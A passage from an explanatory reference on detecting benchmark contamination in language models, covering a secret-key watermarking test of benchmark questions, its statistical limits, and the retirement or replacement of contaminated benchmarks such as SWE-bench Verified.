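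A model that trains on these questions may learn to favour the same green tokens. To test for this, an auditor runs the questions through the model and records its most likely next token at each position. If the watermark has no influence, about half of these predictions should be green. If 5,160 of 10,000 are green, the p-value is about 0.0007. The auditor counts each combination of context and prediction only once, because counting repeats would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

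Sander and colleagues tested this by training models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and different numbers of benchmark copies. The p-value was about 0.001 when contamination raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5 points, and near 0.5 for uncontaminated models. Rewording the questions to add the watermark changed their difficulty little in most cases, although one small model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 38% to 42%. Its accuracy also rose when they reworded the questions without a watermark.

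With the secret key, the maintainer knows how often green tokens should appear by chance, so the test doesn't need clean controls and avoids the mismatched ones that undermine many other tests. For the reason given at the start of this reference, the p-value is not a limit on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, although Sander and colleagues describe it as one. The auditor needs the model's predictions at every position in the questions, so for a closed model the developer would have to run the test. Paraphrasing or translating the questions could remove the pattern, because it depends on the exact tokens.

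A watermark doesn't identify seen items either, because one question has too few tokens. If an auditor scored 20 predictions on a question the model had never seen, 14 or more would be green about 6% of the time. Flagging questions at that threshold would produce about 58 false alarms across 1,000 unseen questions of this length.

### Retiring a benchmark

Developers have often responded to contamination without trying to remove the contaminated examples. Soofi S's developers, for example, withdrew its GPQA scores, which dealt with that model's contamination and left the benchmark intact for everyone else.

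OpenAI went further with SWE-bench Verified and stopped using the benchmark. When it announced the decision, it noted that the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark was also becoming less informative. Removing the tasks that models could reproduce would not have fixed the faulty tests OpenAI's reviewers had found.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the software company Tessl, it has 1,865 tasks, split between public, held-out and commercial code. Because the held-out and commercial tasks are private, its maintainers can compare public and private scores, as with GIM. But tasks from commercial codebases may be harder or easier than tasks from public ones, so a gap between the two scores could appear without contamination.

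OpenAI later audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Keeping tasks private protects them from leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults like these.
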